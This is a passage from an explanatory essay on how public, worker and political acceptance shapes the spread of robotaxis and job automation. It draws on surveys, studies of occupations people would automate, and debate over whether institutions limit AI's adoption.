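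### Could robotaxis create their own acceptance?

Deployment could also affect attitudes, but exposure to robotaxis can't be the main reason that countries differ. Robotaxis had been common in several Chinese cities for years before the survey, and people there may feel safe because they have seen the cars work. But Thailand and Malaysia scored higher than China without that experience, and the United States scored far lower even though it had robotaxis too.

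Waymo's service could still change minds locally without the change showing up in a national survey. Its service areas contain about 6 million of the more than 260 million American adults, or 2.3 percent. Even if all 6 million went from uncomfortable to comfortable with self-driving cars, the national figure would rise by only 2.3 points, less than the survey's margin of error.

Repeated surveys could test this much better. The Ipsos study is the first of a planned series, according to VanNieuwkuyk. If Waymo opens in London, researchers could compare changes in opinion there with changes in a British city without robotaxis. They would need to survey the same people before and after the launch, because a successful service might also attract new residents who like it.

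### Which jobs would Americans let AI take over?

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) tried to separate two reasons people resist AI at work. Some think the AI would do the job badly, an objection that should fade as the AI improves. Others think a machine should not do the job however good it is.

A survey of 2,357 American adults covered 940 occupations. Participants each rated some of these occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an AI that did the job better than a human at lower cost. They supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with the better one. They found automating about 12 percent of the occupations morally repugnant.

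| Occupation | Repugnance at automating it |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.2 |
| Transportation planners | 2.4 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.5 |
| Judges in administrative cases | 5.6 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Childcare workers | 5.9 |
| Clergy | 5.9 |

Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. At first, the public didn't support automation in 70 percent of occupations. The prospect of a better, cheaper AI won support in two fifths of these, or 28 percent of all occupations. The public still didn't support automating the other 42 percent, which include bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators, although most of these occupations didn't provoke strong moral objections. Some participants may not have believed that AI could be that good, and others may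 simply prefer that a person do the work.

The results for individual occupations are also imprecise. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so an occupation near the dividing line could easily have landed on the other side. And because the improved AI was both better and cheaper, the survey can't show which of the two changed people's minds.

If acceptance decided the order in which jobs are automated, the jobs whose automation people find least repugnant would go first. Switchboard operators and file clerks fit this pattern, but machines took over most telephone switching decades ago, and people may accept it because it has already happened. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes mismatches between acceptance and technical capability. The public is ready for AI to replace cashiers and conveyor operators before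 the technology can do so, but rejects it for fraud examiners and school psychologists, where the technology is more capable.

Moral objections may also be weaker in private than in a survey. Many people already discuss emotional problems with chatbots, and someone who does can still think it wrong to replace therapists. Participants judged jobs for society as a whole and weren't asked about automating their own. Riley says in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening."

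### Do workers get the automation they want?

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to completely take over particular tasks in their own jobs, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do the same tasks.

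Workers had a positive view of automating 46 percent of the 844 tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17 percent. They also resisted automating tasks they enjoyed.

How much workers wanted a task automated had little to do with how well AI could do it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Developers don't seem to have followed workers' wishes. When the researchers matched start-ups from the investment firm Y Combinator with the tasks, 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers would rather keep doing themselves.

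The researchers also compared their results with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of use. If all 104 occupations had used it equally, those ten would have accounted for nearly 10 percent. Some of the ten may employ few people, and early chatbot users were not typical workers. Still, the comparison suggests that people who want automation aren't necessarily the first to get it.

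The experts' ratings are out of date because AI has improved a lot since early 2025. This improvement probably doesn't bring what AI can do closer to what workers want it to do, because the additional tasks it can do include ones workers want to keep. The employer normally decides whether to use it. Unlike a passenger, who can choose another taxi, an office worker who rejects the company's software may have to find another job.

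Workers can still affect which uses are automated first by leaving an occupation or never entering it. Salman's *End of the Road?* (2025) found that in parts of the United States more exposed to autonomous vehicles, fewer people got commercial driving licences, truck-driving employment fell, and the remaining drivers worked longer hours. If people avoid trucking because they expect machines to take over, drivers become scarcer, which makes driverless trucks more attractive.

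### When people who don't ride decide

Voters and workers can delay robotaxis before any passenger can refuse to ride in one. In March 2026, the University of California San Diego published an analysis of a Pew survey of 4,631 American adults. About 85 percent expected drivers to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles, 46 percent thought the vehicles would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 62 percent said they would probably or definitely not ride in one.

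The answers date from late 2021, as HealthDay (2026) notes. Few Americans could take a robotaxi then, so the answers are a poor guide to how many people would ride now. Behram Wali, who led the analysis, argues that making people more familiar with the technology won't be enough, because willingness to ride is directly tied to fears about jobs and inequality.

Differences between groups complicate that argument. People with more education, higher incomes or more knowledge of automated vehicles were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. Someone who dislikes what robotaxis do to drivers may still ride in them and express that worry by voting.

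Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* provides some evidence that fear of losing work to automation has political effects. In a representative sample of American workers, those who thought they were more likely to lose their job to a machine were also more likely to intend to join a union and to favour higher taxes and government support. They also differed in how they intended to vote.

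Organised groups have had mixed success in the disputes over driverless vehicles. Transport workers and drivers helped to keep commercial services out of New York and Massachusetts, but the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed a requirement for human monitors. In three other disputes, the opponents also lost:

- **California.** Legislators passed union-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy autonomous trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.
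- **San Francisco.** City officials, including the fire chief, opposed unlimited commercial robotaxi service in 2023. A state commission approved it anyway.
- **Wuhan.** A taxi company asked the authorities in 2024 to limit Baidu's robotaxis because they were taking drivers' work. The service kept growing.

In each dispute, the outcome depended on which official had the final say. Many people in New York and Boston already travel by taxi, so without the political opposition, the two cities would probably have been among any robotaxi company's first choices.

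The contrast between users and politicians is clearest in India, where people scored +47 in the Ipsos survey but the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has repeatedly said he won't allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. Low wages might have kept robotaxis out anyway. In Britain, politicians are more willing than the public to allow driverless cars. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to permit them, and the government later brought the first commercial trials forward to 2026. But when YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults in January whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on the roads, 62 percent said no and 20 percent said yes.

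These cases suggest that a small group with a lot to lose can matter more than a mildly worried majority. Taxi drivers may lose their livelihood to robotaxis, while most people who tell pollsters they dislike robotaxis won't change their vote over it.

### Can more capable AI overcome human limits?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects on society are limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but an organisation that buys a better system still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to shorten them.

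This claim is broader than saying that users' acceptance sets the pace, because it also includes laws, professional habits and management. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would spread much more slowly than it improved, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power similarly took decades to transform factories, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine.

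Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligent AI would sweep such obstacles aside. Their example is the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts a century of progress in a few years. But the essay is more careful than that label suggests. Amodei accepts that laws, slow experiments and people's habits limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and argues that intelligence will increasingly find ways around them.

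Slow institutions may limit AI less than expected. AI can help with the slow work by designing trials, preparing applications for regulators or training staff. New companies can also compete with old organisations instead of changing them, as Waymo did when it built its own service rather than wait for taxi firms to reorganise. Users can bypass institutions too. Half of American adults have made an important health decision with AI and without a professional. More generally, oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the comparison with earlier technologies understates how different AI may be.

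AI may spread faster than past technologies did. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but a sufficiently capable AI might redesign a hospital's procedures. It would still need the hospital's permission, and hospitals that refuse could survive for years if the law or their patients protect them from competition.

The deployment of driverless vehicles suggests that acceptance is the limit in some places and technology is the limit in others. A better driving system would not by itself get Waymo a permit in New York. But Texas had allowed driverless vehicles for about eight years before Aurora's trucks were ready to use its highways, and more capable AI could have shortened that wait.
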